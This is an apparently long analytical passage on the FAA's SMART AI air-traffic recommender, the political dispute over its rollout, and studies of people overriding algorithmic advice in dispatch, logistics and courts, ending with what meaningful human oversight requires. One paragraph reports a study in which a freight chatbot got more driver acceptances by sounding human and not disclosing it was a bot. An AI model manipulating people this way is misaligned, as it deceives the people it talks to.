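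They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records such overrides. A controller can always refuse a reroute that would cause a loss of separation. It is less clear what happens when the controller merely thinks the reroute is a bad idea. If nobody records the refusal, the SMART center will not learn that its advice was poor and may repeat it the next day.

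### What the results leave out

When the FAA announced the expansion, it credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, according to Pope. Each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of 30 hours and just under 14,400 gallons. Over 50 days, that is fewer than four flights a day, which is small even for one region but consistent with a cautious start.

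The FAA also cited a flight from Tampa to Dallas that arrived 42 minutes sooner because of the system's recommendations. This route runs along the Gulf coast, far from Washington, so the flight may not be one of the 180.

The published figures do not include how many recommendations SMART produced or how many were rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown. It would be 90% if SMART produced 200 recommendations, but 10% if it produced 1,800. A low rate might mean that the advice was poor, that managers distrusted good advice, or that the advice arrived too late to use. A high rate could mean that the advice was excellent or that nobody examined it closely. To distinguish between these explanations, the FAA would need to record the reasons for rejections and have experts judge a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

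The average saving of 10 minutes depends on an estimate of how long each aircraft would have taken on the route it did not fly. If the estimate assumed a long wait for a storm that in fact passed quickly, the actual saving was smaller. The figures also cover only the flights that SMART helped reroute. If one of these flights takes a slot in a neighbouring sector that another flight would have used, it may delay that flight, and the benefit to the whole system is then smaller than the sum of the savings.

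The FAA published no safety measures with these results. Wilkinson reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than improve safety. However, the FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also links SMART to safety. It states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that SMART "helps them do that". Even a tool meant only to save time can do harm, for example by sending too many aircraft into one sector. The FAA could count how often traffic in a sector exceeded planned capacity after a reroute, and how often controllers had to reverse the reroute.

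A clean record over 180 flights would not be strong evidence of safety. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 180 flights, that upper limit is 1.7%, or one in 60. Air traffic agencies want assurance about events many thousands of times rarer.

### The dispute

The FAA defends SMART by saying that people make the decisions and the software is kept away from the systems that control aircraft. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Duffy said at the launch. He has also called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. In the FAA's view, SMART gives traffic managers better information so that controllers can concentrate on separation.

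Democrats in Congress have led the opposition. On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called on the FAA to suspend it. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries. A week after that article appeared, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking the FAA to pause the system. He wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified testing, with the findings made public.

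In the letter, dated 9 October, the lawmakers complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that front-line staff heard about SMART only days before the launch, or not at all. They also questioned the choice of Washington for the first trial. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people, and the region's airspace is among the busiest in the country. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety review, and whether it classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, a category for which federal policy requires testing before use.

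On 13 October most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to review the system. They wanted it to examine the FAA's management of safety risks, its performance measures, and its strategy for development and deployment (Wilkinson 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They wrote that front-line safety staff "apparently had little to no input into SMART's development" and had received limited training. The earlier letter had asked about consultation with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union.

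The committee members also feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". The likelihood of this depends on the kind of AI SMART uses. Hallucination usually means that a language model produces a plausible statement with no basis in its data. The FAA describes SMART as predictive AI, and a forecasting model typically fails by predicting too much or too little traffic instead. Lawmakers asked the FAA in October which models SMART uses. If it also includes a language model, for instance to write summaries for the specialists, the concern would apply more directly.

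When the FAA announced the contract, Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, welcomed SMART as "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were coordinating closely with the agency. By September some in the industry were less comfortable. The October letter cited airline officials who thought the tool was not ready to transform flight operations immediately. The two positions are compatible, since an airline can want more efficient routes and still object to when the FAA starts changing them.

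Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion. They called it the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART. They also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who objected to the speed of the rollout. They set a deadline of 30 November (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. No reply had appeared in the news by early December, although the FAA may have sent one privately.

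The lawmakers also asked how air traffic control would keep working if SMART failed. A failure seems manageable at present, because the FAA describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and traffic managers could go back to the methods they used in August. A failure will be harder to manage once the Command Center depends on the larger platform in the same contract, because losing that platform could affect the data used for all traffic management.

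The FAA has the stronger argument about immediate danger to aircraft. SMART works hours ahead, several people can stop its recommendations, and controllers still have to keep aircraft apart whatever route they fly. A bad recommendation is therefore much more likely to cause a delay than a collision. But this does not answer the complaint about testing. The assurance that a human decides shows the public who is responsible, but not whether local managers have the training and time to recognise a bad recommendation. If the FAA has evaluated this, it could settle much of the dispute by publishing the results.

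### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the nationwide expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time. Radar data and radio communication had become unreliable, though neither failed completely. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network.

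The timing led many people to suspect SMART, but the FAA has ruled it out as a cause. Duffy said that evening that SMART is not connected to STARS, the system controllers use for traffic around airports, or to ERAM, its counterpart in the en route centers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Air Space Intelligence also denied that its products or their integration with the FAA had caused the outage. When Duffy spoke, investigators had not finished their work but had found no sign of a cyberattack or AI-related interference.

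SMART can therefore affect a controller's work only through other people. It cannot change what appears on a radar screen or send an instruction to a cockpit. But if managers accept a poor reroute, a controller will still have to handle the extra aircraft in their sector.

Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, mentions an older criticism that SMART will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. On the day SMART launched, a construction crew in New Jersey accidentally cut a fibre line, and the FAA had to pause flights across the Northeast. Better congestion forecasts do not prevent such failures, which can cause delays far longer than the time SMART has so far saved.

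### Tools closer to the controller

Arrival sequencing is probably the best-established form of advice in air traffic control. The software predicts when each aircraft will reach the airport, puts them in order, and calculates when each should cross certain points on the way in. Controllers then have to make the aircraft meet those times. Suppose an airliner 200 miles from one of these points is flying at 450 knots and would arrive 3 minutes early. Slowing to about 404 knots or taking a small detour would make it arrive on time. Many agencies have used arrival sequencing for decades, with ordinary calculation rather than machine learning.

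The FAA's conflict probe, which is in daily use, shows red and yellow alerts but does not recommend a solution. British en route controllers have had a more interactive version since 2011. Before speaking to the pilot, a controller can try out an instruction on the screen, such as a climb to 36,000 feet, and see whether it would bring the aircraft near another one. The controller proposes the instruction and the software checks it, which is the reverse of how a recommender works. Because controllers must think about the traffic before they can propose anything, they are less likely to approve a plan without understanding it.

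Much of the new equipment at airports provides information. The U.S. Department of Transportation plans to have surveillance from its Surface Awareness Initiative, which shows tower controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground, at 200 airports by the end of 2028. It also wants new Terminal Flight Data Manager tools at 89 airports by then. These tools replace paper flight strips with electronic ones and, at some airports, help decide when aircraft should leave the gate.

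Aimee, a system made by Searidge Technologies, uses machine learning to interpret camera images. NATS began testing it at Heathrow in 2019. Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres tall, so low cloud can hide the runways from the controllers even when visibility on the ground is good. They then have to rely on radar and leave more space between arrivals, which reduces the number of landings. Aimee uses cameras below the cloud to detect when an aircraft has left the runway, and informs the controller, who decides whether to clear the next aircraft to land.

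Aimee reports a fact rather than recommending an action or warning of a problem, but an error could still be more dangerous than a bad recommendation from SMART. If it reported an occupied runway as clear, the controller might have less than a minute to notice, and in cloud could not check by looking out of the window. How dangerous a tool is depends on how much time there is to notice an error and whether there is another way to check, as well as on whether the tool gives advice.

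ARGOS is closer to the recommenders that researchers test in simulators. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, developed the prototype at its Maastricht control centre, which handles the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. ARGOS looks for conflicts and works out clearances to resolve them. It is a recommender as long as a controller reviews each clearance. Eurocontrol eventually wants software to handle uncomplicated flights by itself and leave the rest to people. ARGOS would then be an automatic controller for the uncomplicated flights. Human controllers would share a sector with it and would need to know at every moment which aircraft were theirs.

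| Tool | What it provides | How far ahead it works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Recommends routes and departure times to traffic managers | Hours or more | Operational in the United States since September 2026 |
| Arrival sequencing | Recommends a landing order and crossing times, sometimes also speeds | Tens of minutes | Operational |
| Conflict probe | Alerts the controller, or checks an instruction the controller is considering | Minutes | Operational |
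| Aimee | Reports whether a runway is clear | Seconds | On trial at Heathrow from 2019 |
| ARGOS | Recommends clearances, with automatic control of simple flights as a later aim | Minutes | Prototype |
| AWARE conflict tool | Recommends one manoeuvre, chosen by fixed rules | Up to 15 minutes | Research prototype |
| Project Bluebird's agents | Choose instructions for a whole sector | Minutes | Research, in a simulator |

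No learned system yet appears to recommend separation instructions to controllers handling live traffic. Carvell and colleagues noted in 2026 that the current tools for this task do not suggest actions. The AWARE prototype does, but it uses fixed rules, and the networks trained by reinforcement learning have worked only in simulation.

SMART reached live traffic first partly because its advice is easier to refuse. If a manager doubts a reroute three hours before departure and leaves the flight on its original path, the worst likely result is a delay. A controller who rejects an advisory two minutes before a loss of separation has to find another solution at once. An agency that wants to introduce such advisories will need evidence about how controllers behave in those two minutes, which the results from SMART cannot provide.

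## AI advice in logistics and airline dispatch, and what happens when people override it

Air Space Intelligence, the company behind the FAA's SMART system, first sold its route software to an airline. Alaska Airlines has used the software, called Flyways, since 2021, and in an earlier trial its dispatchers accepted about a third of the suggestions. Couriers and warehouse workers also get advice from software and often override it. Freight companies record thousands of these decisions a day, so researchers can estimate how overriding the advice affects performance. Most studies find that people do worse on average when they override it, although some people and some kinds of override do better.

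### Route suggestions at Alaska Airlines

*Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (Kahn, 2021) describes how the airline's dispatchers used to choose from a menu of "canned routes", such as one from Seattle to Boston for a strong westerly wind and another for a southerly wind. They considered the weather, closed airspace and their own sense of how busy the destination would be, but could not take into account the flight plans of all the other aircraft due to fly that day. Flyways, the airline's AI system, includes those flight plans and suggests a route to the dispatcher when it finds one that would use less fuel than the canned route. It can also revise its suggestion in the last two hours before take-off, whereas dispatchers used to choose a route once and not change it.

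The dispatcher decides whether to use the AI's suggestion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996), the dispatcher and the captain may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. A dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch, which seems to rule out delegating it to software.

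Alaska Airlines (2021) reported that Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of mainline flights in the six-month trial, and that dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. If each of those flights had one recommendation, about one flight in five changed its route. Pasha Saleh, the airline's director of flight operations, gave Kahn two reasons for the rejections. The FAA prefers airlines to use certain routes, and dispatchers know it may refuse even a more efficient alternative. Dispatchers may also be uncomfortable with a route that leads straight towards a storm, even though the software predicts the storm will have gone by the time the aircraft arrives.

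A dispatcher can be right to reject such a route even if the forecast is probably correct. The trial saved an average of 5.3 minutes per flight. Suppose a suggestion would save that much if the storm clears but lead to a 40-minute detour if it does not. The suggestion saves time on average only if the forecast is right more than 88% of the time. A dispatcher who gives the forecast an 80% chance of being right should reject the suggestion, and will then see the storm clear four times out of five. Someone who later reviewed these rejections one by one would think most of them were mistakes.

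Alaska Airlines expected dispatchers to accept more suggestions as they got used to the software, but it does not appear to have published a later acceptance rate. When it renewed the contract, it reported that Flyways had presented options for 55% of flights and had cut fuel use by 3 to 5% on flights longer than four hours. The total saving was 1.2 million gallons in a year, around 0.2% of the about 750 million gallons the airline burned annually before the pandemic, so most flights must save little or nothing.

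Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports management's account that Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results. The airline also told Rose that it saves about a million gallons of fuel a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours. At the rate the FAA reported for SMART, about 480 gallons for each hour saved, a million gallons corresponds to only about 2,100 hours, so the airline may be counting the hours and the fuel over different periods.

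### Freight offers that no dispatcher approves

Some freight companies have gone further and let software offer work directly to the people who will do it. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking describes one such system, Digital Dispatch, owned by the American freight broker C.H. Robinson. The software picks a load based on a trucking company's recent searches and the trucks it has advertised as available, then notifies the company immediately, one load at a time. C.H. Robinson says the system books loads four times faster than traditional methods.

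The software makes the offer without waiting for a dispatcher, but the trucking company can still turn it down. The level of automation therefore depends on whose job one considers. On the ten-level scale, the system is at level 7 or higher for the broker's staff, because the software has already acted, and at level 4 for the trucking company, which receives a single suggestion.

Software has also taken over much of the routine communication in trucking. According to FreightWaves' *AI moving from back office to driver's seat in trucking operations*, it now handles status updates, load searches and "check calls", which are calls to ask where a truck is. Datatruck, which sells software for this, still leaves negotiating loads to people because it thinks AI is not ready.

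Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. The best independent evidence is older. *Chatbots in Logistics* (2022) describes an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform used a voice chatbot to phone more than 10,000 drivers and offer them freight. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot talked. Fewer drivers responded when it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. When it used interjections and filler words, as people do, more drivers responded, they talked for longer, and they were more inclined to accept the order. The filler words helped about as much whether or not the chatbot disclosed what it was.

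None of these changes improved the loads. A company that judges its dispatching software by how many offers drivers accept could therefore raise that number by changing the voice. The right to decline may also be worth little if the platform sends fewer offers to drivers who use it. This is one of the concerns behind employment rules on automated task allocation.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer when they did.

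The researchers attribute the departures to two causes. In an "information deviation", the worker has information the software lacks and knows of a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the instruction would work, but the worker cannot follow it exactly or does not want to. Suppose the database lists a winter coat as 8 centimetres thick, but it is 12 and the recommended box will not close. Any sensible worker would take a larger one. If six items do fit in the recommended box, but only in one arrangement, a worker in a hurry may take a larger box rather than look for that arrangement. Both cases appear in the warehouse's records as a switch to a larger box, but the company should correct its database in the first and give an easier instruction in the second.

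The team built a new version of the software that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instruction for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. Among the packages the new version targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

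Because the assignment was random, the improvement can be credited to the new software. But the experiment compared two kinds of advice and had no group of workers who always had to follow the old instructions, so it doesn't show how many of the original switches were good decisions. The new version also adjusts its advice in advance to match what workers are likely to do, whatever their reasons, which is acceptable when the result is some extra cardboard and truck space.

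The distinction also helps explain the rejections at Alaska Airlines. A dispatcher who turns down a route because the FAA will refuse it has better information than the software. One who turns down a route to avoid a storm may have the same information and understand the suggestion, but give more weight to the chance that the forecast is wrong. Correcting the data would not settle that disagreement. The airline would have to decide how much risk of a long detour to accept in order to save five minutes.

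### Couriers in Shanghai

Couriers can usually deliver their parcels in any order. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied how couriers use this freedom. They had six months of delivery records for 1,733 couriers in Shanghai who worked for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. They did not know what advice the couriers had seen, if any, so they worked out a recommended order themselves for each of 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. A machine-learning model predicted the travel time from each stop to every other at that hour and on that day of the week, and a solver found the fastest order.

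Couriers chose the same next stop as the solver 47% of the time. Their choices matched 65% of the time with two parcels left, when random choice would give 50%, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more left. Couriers tended to go to a nearby stop, even when this meant a long drive later. If the solver's choice was about 37% farther away, in both distance and travel time, they were more likely than not to go elsewhere.

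In the median case, the route a courier chose had a predicted time 54% longer than the solver's, and only 6.2% of couriers' routes were as fast as the solver's or faster. The median excess was 80% on long routes and 29% on short ones. Experience made surprisingly little difference to a typical route, with a median excess of 54% for couriers who had worked for more than 11 days and 55% for newer ones. It seems mainly to prevent very slow routes. The worst 1% of routes took at least 8.6 times as long as the solver's among new couriers, and at least 4.4 times as long among the others.

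Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the couriers' choices harm efficiency. That is probably true of many routes, but the loss may be smaller than 54%. The records contain nothing about the customers, so a courier who hurried to an office before its reception closed appears to have made a poor choice. The predicted times are also rough. They include the time to park and hand over the parcel, which is why the median speed in the data is below 3 kilometres an hour, slower than walking. When a solver uses rough predictions to pick the fastest of thousands of possible delivery sequences, it tends to pick one whose time the model has underestimated, so part of its apparent advantage may be due to prediction error.

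The researchers also argue that the couriers did not know more about the traffic than the model did, because the routes that departed furthest from the solver's did not run faster than predicted. But a courier who drives around a traffic jam takes about as long as the model predicts for the route driven. The time saved is the time the courier would have lost in the jam, which the records do not measure.

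Studies of real recommendations can lack a record of what was recommended. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite Li and Phillips (2018), who reported that couriers departed from the order they had been given for 75% of deliveries. Amazon also gives its drivers a computed route, which they adjust as they go. When it organised a public routing competition, it asked teams to predict the order in which drivers had visited their stops. However, it did not release the computed routes, as Cook, Held and Helsgaun explain in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). The teams could therefore learn how good drivers deliver parcels, but could not tell which instructions those drivers had ignored.

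### A congested school street

Records of completed routes cannot settle whether an override was right. For example, a driver has three stops left at 8:25 on a school morning. The software recommends A, then B, then C, and predicts driving times of 4, 6 and 5 minutes, or 15 in all. A is on a street with a school, and the driver expects parents' cars to block it until the bell rings at 8:45. The driver instead goes to B, C and then A, which takes 7, 5 and 9 minutes, or 21 in all, and finds the school street clear.

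The completed route shows that the driver ignored the advice and took 6 minutes longer than the software predicted. Whether this was a mistake depends on how long the van would have been stuck at 8:25.

| Delay on the school street at 8:25 | Recommended order | Driver's order | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | Loses 6 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | None |
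| 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes | Saves 4 minutes |

Collecting more routes does not solve the problem. Suppose that on 80 of 100 mornings the street is clear, and the driver follows the advice and takes 15 minutes. On the other 20 there is a 10-minute jam, and the driver goes to B first and takes 21 minutes. In the company's data, routes with an override will take 6 minutes longer, even though each override saved 4 minutes, because the advised route would have taken 25. The comparison is misleading because the driver followed the advice only on mornings without a jam.

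To judge the override, the company would need to keep the recommendation as the driver saw it, with the time and the predicted minutes. It would also need the traffic speed on the school street at 8:25, perhaps from another van or a traffic service. The driver could record a reason before setting off, since a reason given at the end of the shift may be an excuse. The company should also check what happened afterwards. According to *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023), workers pack the van to suit the planned order, so a driver who changes the order may lose time looking for parcels. A customer at B or C who was not expecting the van so early may also have been out.

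Even then, the company should not judge the driver on one morning. If a 10-minute jam occurs on seven school mornings out of ten, going to A first adds an average of 7 minutes, while avoiding it adds 6. The driver is right not to go there first, even on the three mornings when the street turns out to be clear.

A randomised experiment would be the most reliable way to measure the value of overrides. Whenever drivers asked to skip a stop, the software could approve a random half of the requests and decline the rest. The difference in total time between the two groups would show how much time the overrides saved or lost, and the test would cause a few minutes' delay on some mornings. The Alibaba experiment randomised the advice, which was enough to test new software, but testing the workers' judgement would require randomising whether they may depart from the advice.

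Customers also judge drivers by their routes, with much less data than the company has. In *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery platforms, a courier explained that a detour around congestion appears on the customer's phone as an inexplicable "bent line". One customer thought couriers were "always trying to game the system" by picking up other orders on the way.

### Whose overrides help

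Research in other workplaces has also mostly found that overrides lower performance, with some important exceptions. In their review of this research, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe car industry merchants who reduced profits when they departed from data-driven decisions. Radiologists who reordered their assigned tasks, often to do the quick ones first, were less productive. But more experienced radiologists were more productive even though they reordered tasks more often. Staff who stocked vending machines frequently ignored the software's advice about which products to offer, and sales did not suffer.

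The clearest evidence about individuals who override algorithms comes from American courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail and can override an algorithm's prediction. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to account for this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made overrides worth keeping, which an average over all the judges would have hidden.

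People may also be more likely to have a good reason for a large change than for a small one. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust the software's figures. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, and large ones more accurate. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about something specific, such as a promotion next week, while one who adds 3% may just feel that the number looks low. A courier who chooses the nearest stop out of habit might be making the equivalent of a small adjustment.

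A company could use such findings to decide whose overrides to accept without question. But it would first need a proper measure, because ranking drivers by how closely their times match the predictions would penalise those whose times differ because they know where the traffic jams are.

### People and software compared with either alone

*Dynamics and Impacts of Human-Algorithm Consensus in Logistics Scheduling* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at one of China's largest logistics companies. The company assigned some routes to a group in which staff and an algorithm made scheduling decisions together, and others to a control group in which staff decided alone. The paper contains no results because the researchers had not yet collected the data when they published it.

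Even with results, the experiment could show only whether staff schedule better with the algorithm than without it. To learn whether staff improve the algorithm's schedules, the company would need a third group of routes that the algorithm schedules alone. If staff alone find a good schedule for 70% of routes, the algorithm alone for 85%, and the two together for 80%, the company would see a 10-point gain without the third group and might never discover that staff were making the algorithm's schedules worse.

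A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured each effect as the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI to begin with, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while people and AI who created content together tended to gain. Choosing a route or a box is a decision, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one here.

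The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, combining people with AI showed no clear gain or loss compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger follow-up by the same researchers, found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Newer AI has therefore not removed the problem. But about 94% of the variation among the 171 results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

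Some recent evidence is more favourable to people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who answered questions with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. This may be because they could ask for clarification and build on partial ideas. A courier or dispatcher usually receives one finished proposal to accept or override, which leaves much less room for that kind of help.

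When a situation is unfamiliar to the software, a person also has to know something useful about it to improve on the software's advice, as the driver does about the school street. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested people working with an AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. Even on these examples, where people might be expected to help most, the people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone.

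### Which findings apply to air traffic

In air traffic control, too, some overrides are informed and others are caused by an awkward instruction. A controller may reject an advisory because the neighbouring sector has an unwritten rule about spacing, or because the manoeuvre would need three radio calls in a busy minute. As with SMART, the agency would need a record of the reasons to tell the two apart. And as with the easy and hard mornings, if controllers accept advisories mainly in quiet traffic, the accepted ones will appear to produce better results whether or not the advice was good.

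These numbers do not apply to air traffic controllers, because couriers and airline dispatchers, like the traffic managers who use SMART, can safely ignore the software and work as they did before. Couriers' preference for the nearest stop has no obvious equivalent in air traffic control, although controllers under pressure might similarly favour a manoeuvre that solves the immediate conflict but causes another later.

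Averages are also less useful in air traffic management. If overrides save a parcel company 4 minutes on each of 99 routes and lose it an hour on the hundredth, the company still gains 336 minutes overall. An air traffic agency could not accept one loss of separation in exchange for 99 slightly shorter flights. It would need to know about the hundredth case, and studies of typical performance, such as those in the meta-analysis, would provide little information about it.

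Controllers also get weaker feedback than drivers. A driver who was wrong about the school street may notice when a colleague finishes earlier. A controller who rejects a good advisory and turns a different aircraft will normally see both aircraft pass safely, as they would have if the controller had accepted it. The controller may learn that the chosen solution worked, but not that the rejected one would have left more room. An agency also cannot randomly order controllers to follow advice they believe is unsafe with passengers on board, so the experiment that would settle the matter for couriers is not possible in live traffic.

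Simulators make up for part of this. Researchers can run the same traffic twice, once with the advisory and once with the controller's own solution, and measure how far apart the aircraft pass each time, which is impossible with a school street that has already cleared. This works well for overrides that stem from habit or dislike of the advice, but less well when the controller uses information the software lacks, such as the unwritten rule in the next sector, because the simulator may omit it too.

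## What a person needs in order to override a recommendation

Controllers, traffic managers and dispatchers are nearly always allowed to reject what the software recommends. Whether they can do so in practice depends on when they see the recommendation, how long they have to judge it, what else they know, and whether they could find a better option.

### Advice, consent and veto

People and software can share authority in three ways. Under *advice* (level 4 on the ten-level scale), the software recommends and the person acts. For example, a controller reads the advisory and then decides what to tell the pilot. Under *consent* (level 5), the software acts only after the person agrees. For example, it sends an instruction to the cockpit when the controller clicks "accept". Under *veto* (level 6), the software acts unless the person stops it in time.

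*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, an assistant that can switch between three modes. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In "Proactive-Light", it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In "Proactive-Strong", it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

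When a dispatcher or controller is too busy to respond, the software's proposal is rejected under advice or consent and carried out under veto. Neither default is always safer. If two aircraft are two minutes from a loss of separation and the controller is overloaded, veto protects them when the software's solution is sound, but it also lets a bad solution through.

To override a recommendation, a person needs both formal authority, meaning that the rules permit it, and the practical ability to do it well at that moment and from their position. A night dispatcher with forty trucks and no traffic information may be allowed to reject any route but have no basis for doing so. Conversely, an airline pilot who receives a climb instruction from collision-avoidance equipment is physically able to descend, but the rules forbid it.

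### The argument from final say

Agencies and manufacturers often argue that a system is safe because a human has the final say. For that to follow, several things have to be true whenever the software gives bad advice:

1. The person sees the advice before it takes effect.
2. The person has time to judge it.
3. The person has information that does not come from the software.
4. The person is disposed to check.
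5. The person can produce a better plan.

A controller can override a bad advisory only if all five of these conditions hold at once. If each held independently for 95% of bad advisories, all five would hold for only 77%, and the other 23% would get through. In practice the failures would probably cluster, because a busy sector leaves the controller less time, less attention for checking and fewer free flight levels for another plan. Fewer bad advisories would then get through overall, but a larger share of them would do so in heavy traffic.

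*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, policies and other documents that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

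His other objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Defenders of human oversight reply that people add context and can handle unforeseen events. Green also presents the argument that an official with discretion can respond to a new or unusual situation, while an algorithm keeps applying its existing rules. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Air traffic controllers routinely face unforeseen events, such as a sick passenger or a pilot who turns the wrong way.

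Critics and defenders of human oversight can both be right, because they have different errors in mind. A person may be poor at spotting an ordinary mistake in the hundredth routine advisory of a shift and still be the only one who can deal with a sick passenger. But a controller also needs time and a clear picture of the traffic to handle unforeseen events.

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts the algorithm. His evidence comes largely from courts, police forces and welfare offices, so it cannot establish whether oversight works for controllers, who train for each sector they work and can watch an aircraft respond to their instructions. Complacency and automation bias affect whether controllers are inclined to check a recommendation. The other premises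 depend more on the time available, the equipment and the controller's recent experience.

### A time budget for one conflict

SMART's traffic managers see its recommendations before they take effect, because people have to pass each one along. A controller can miss an advisory that is already on the screen, because it appears beside one aircraft while the controller is looking at another. The time available to handle a conflict therefore starts running when the advisory appears, and the first part of it goes to noticing the advisory.

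The controller then has to understand the conflict, decide and speak. In FAA simulations of a prototype conflict-resolution tool, which the agency reported in 1992, the time from the alert to the spoken instruction was typically 12 to 18 seconds, with a 95th percentile close to 30 seconds. These figures appear in a review of earlier measurements in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, by Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, and do not separate noticing from understanding and deciding. For the decision alone, *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues, uses an average of 2.31 seconds, taken from a study of controllers' reaction times. In that time a controller could accept an advisory that looks familiar, but could hardly check it against a dozen other aircraft.

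The instruction itself is short. An FAA analysis of nearly 8,000 transmissions at the five busiest American approach facilities found that they lasted 2.8 seconds on average, with 1.7 seconds of silence before the next one. The frequency was in use about 62% of the time, so a controller with an urgent instruction might first have to wait for a gap.

Lutz, Chatterji and Idris (2022), in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, measured how long pilots and aircraft take to respond to a controller's instruction. Pilots began to read the instruction back 0.6 seconds after the controller stopped talking. Heading changes became visible in the tracking data after an average of 17 seconds and were complete after 69. Altitude changes also began after 17 seconds but took almost three minutes to complete.

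| Stage | Typical time | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing, understanding and deciding | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Speaking the instruction | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Pilot's readback and start of the turn | 17 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Completing the turn | 52 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Total | 87 seconds | 115 seconds |

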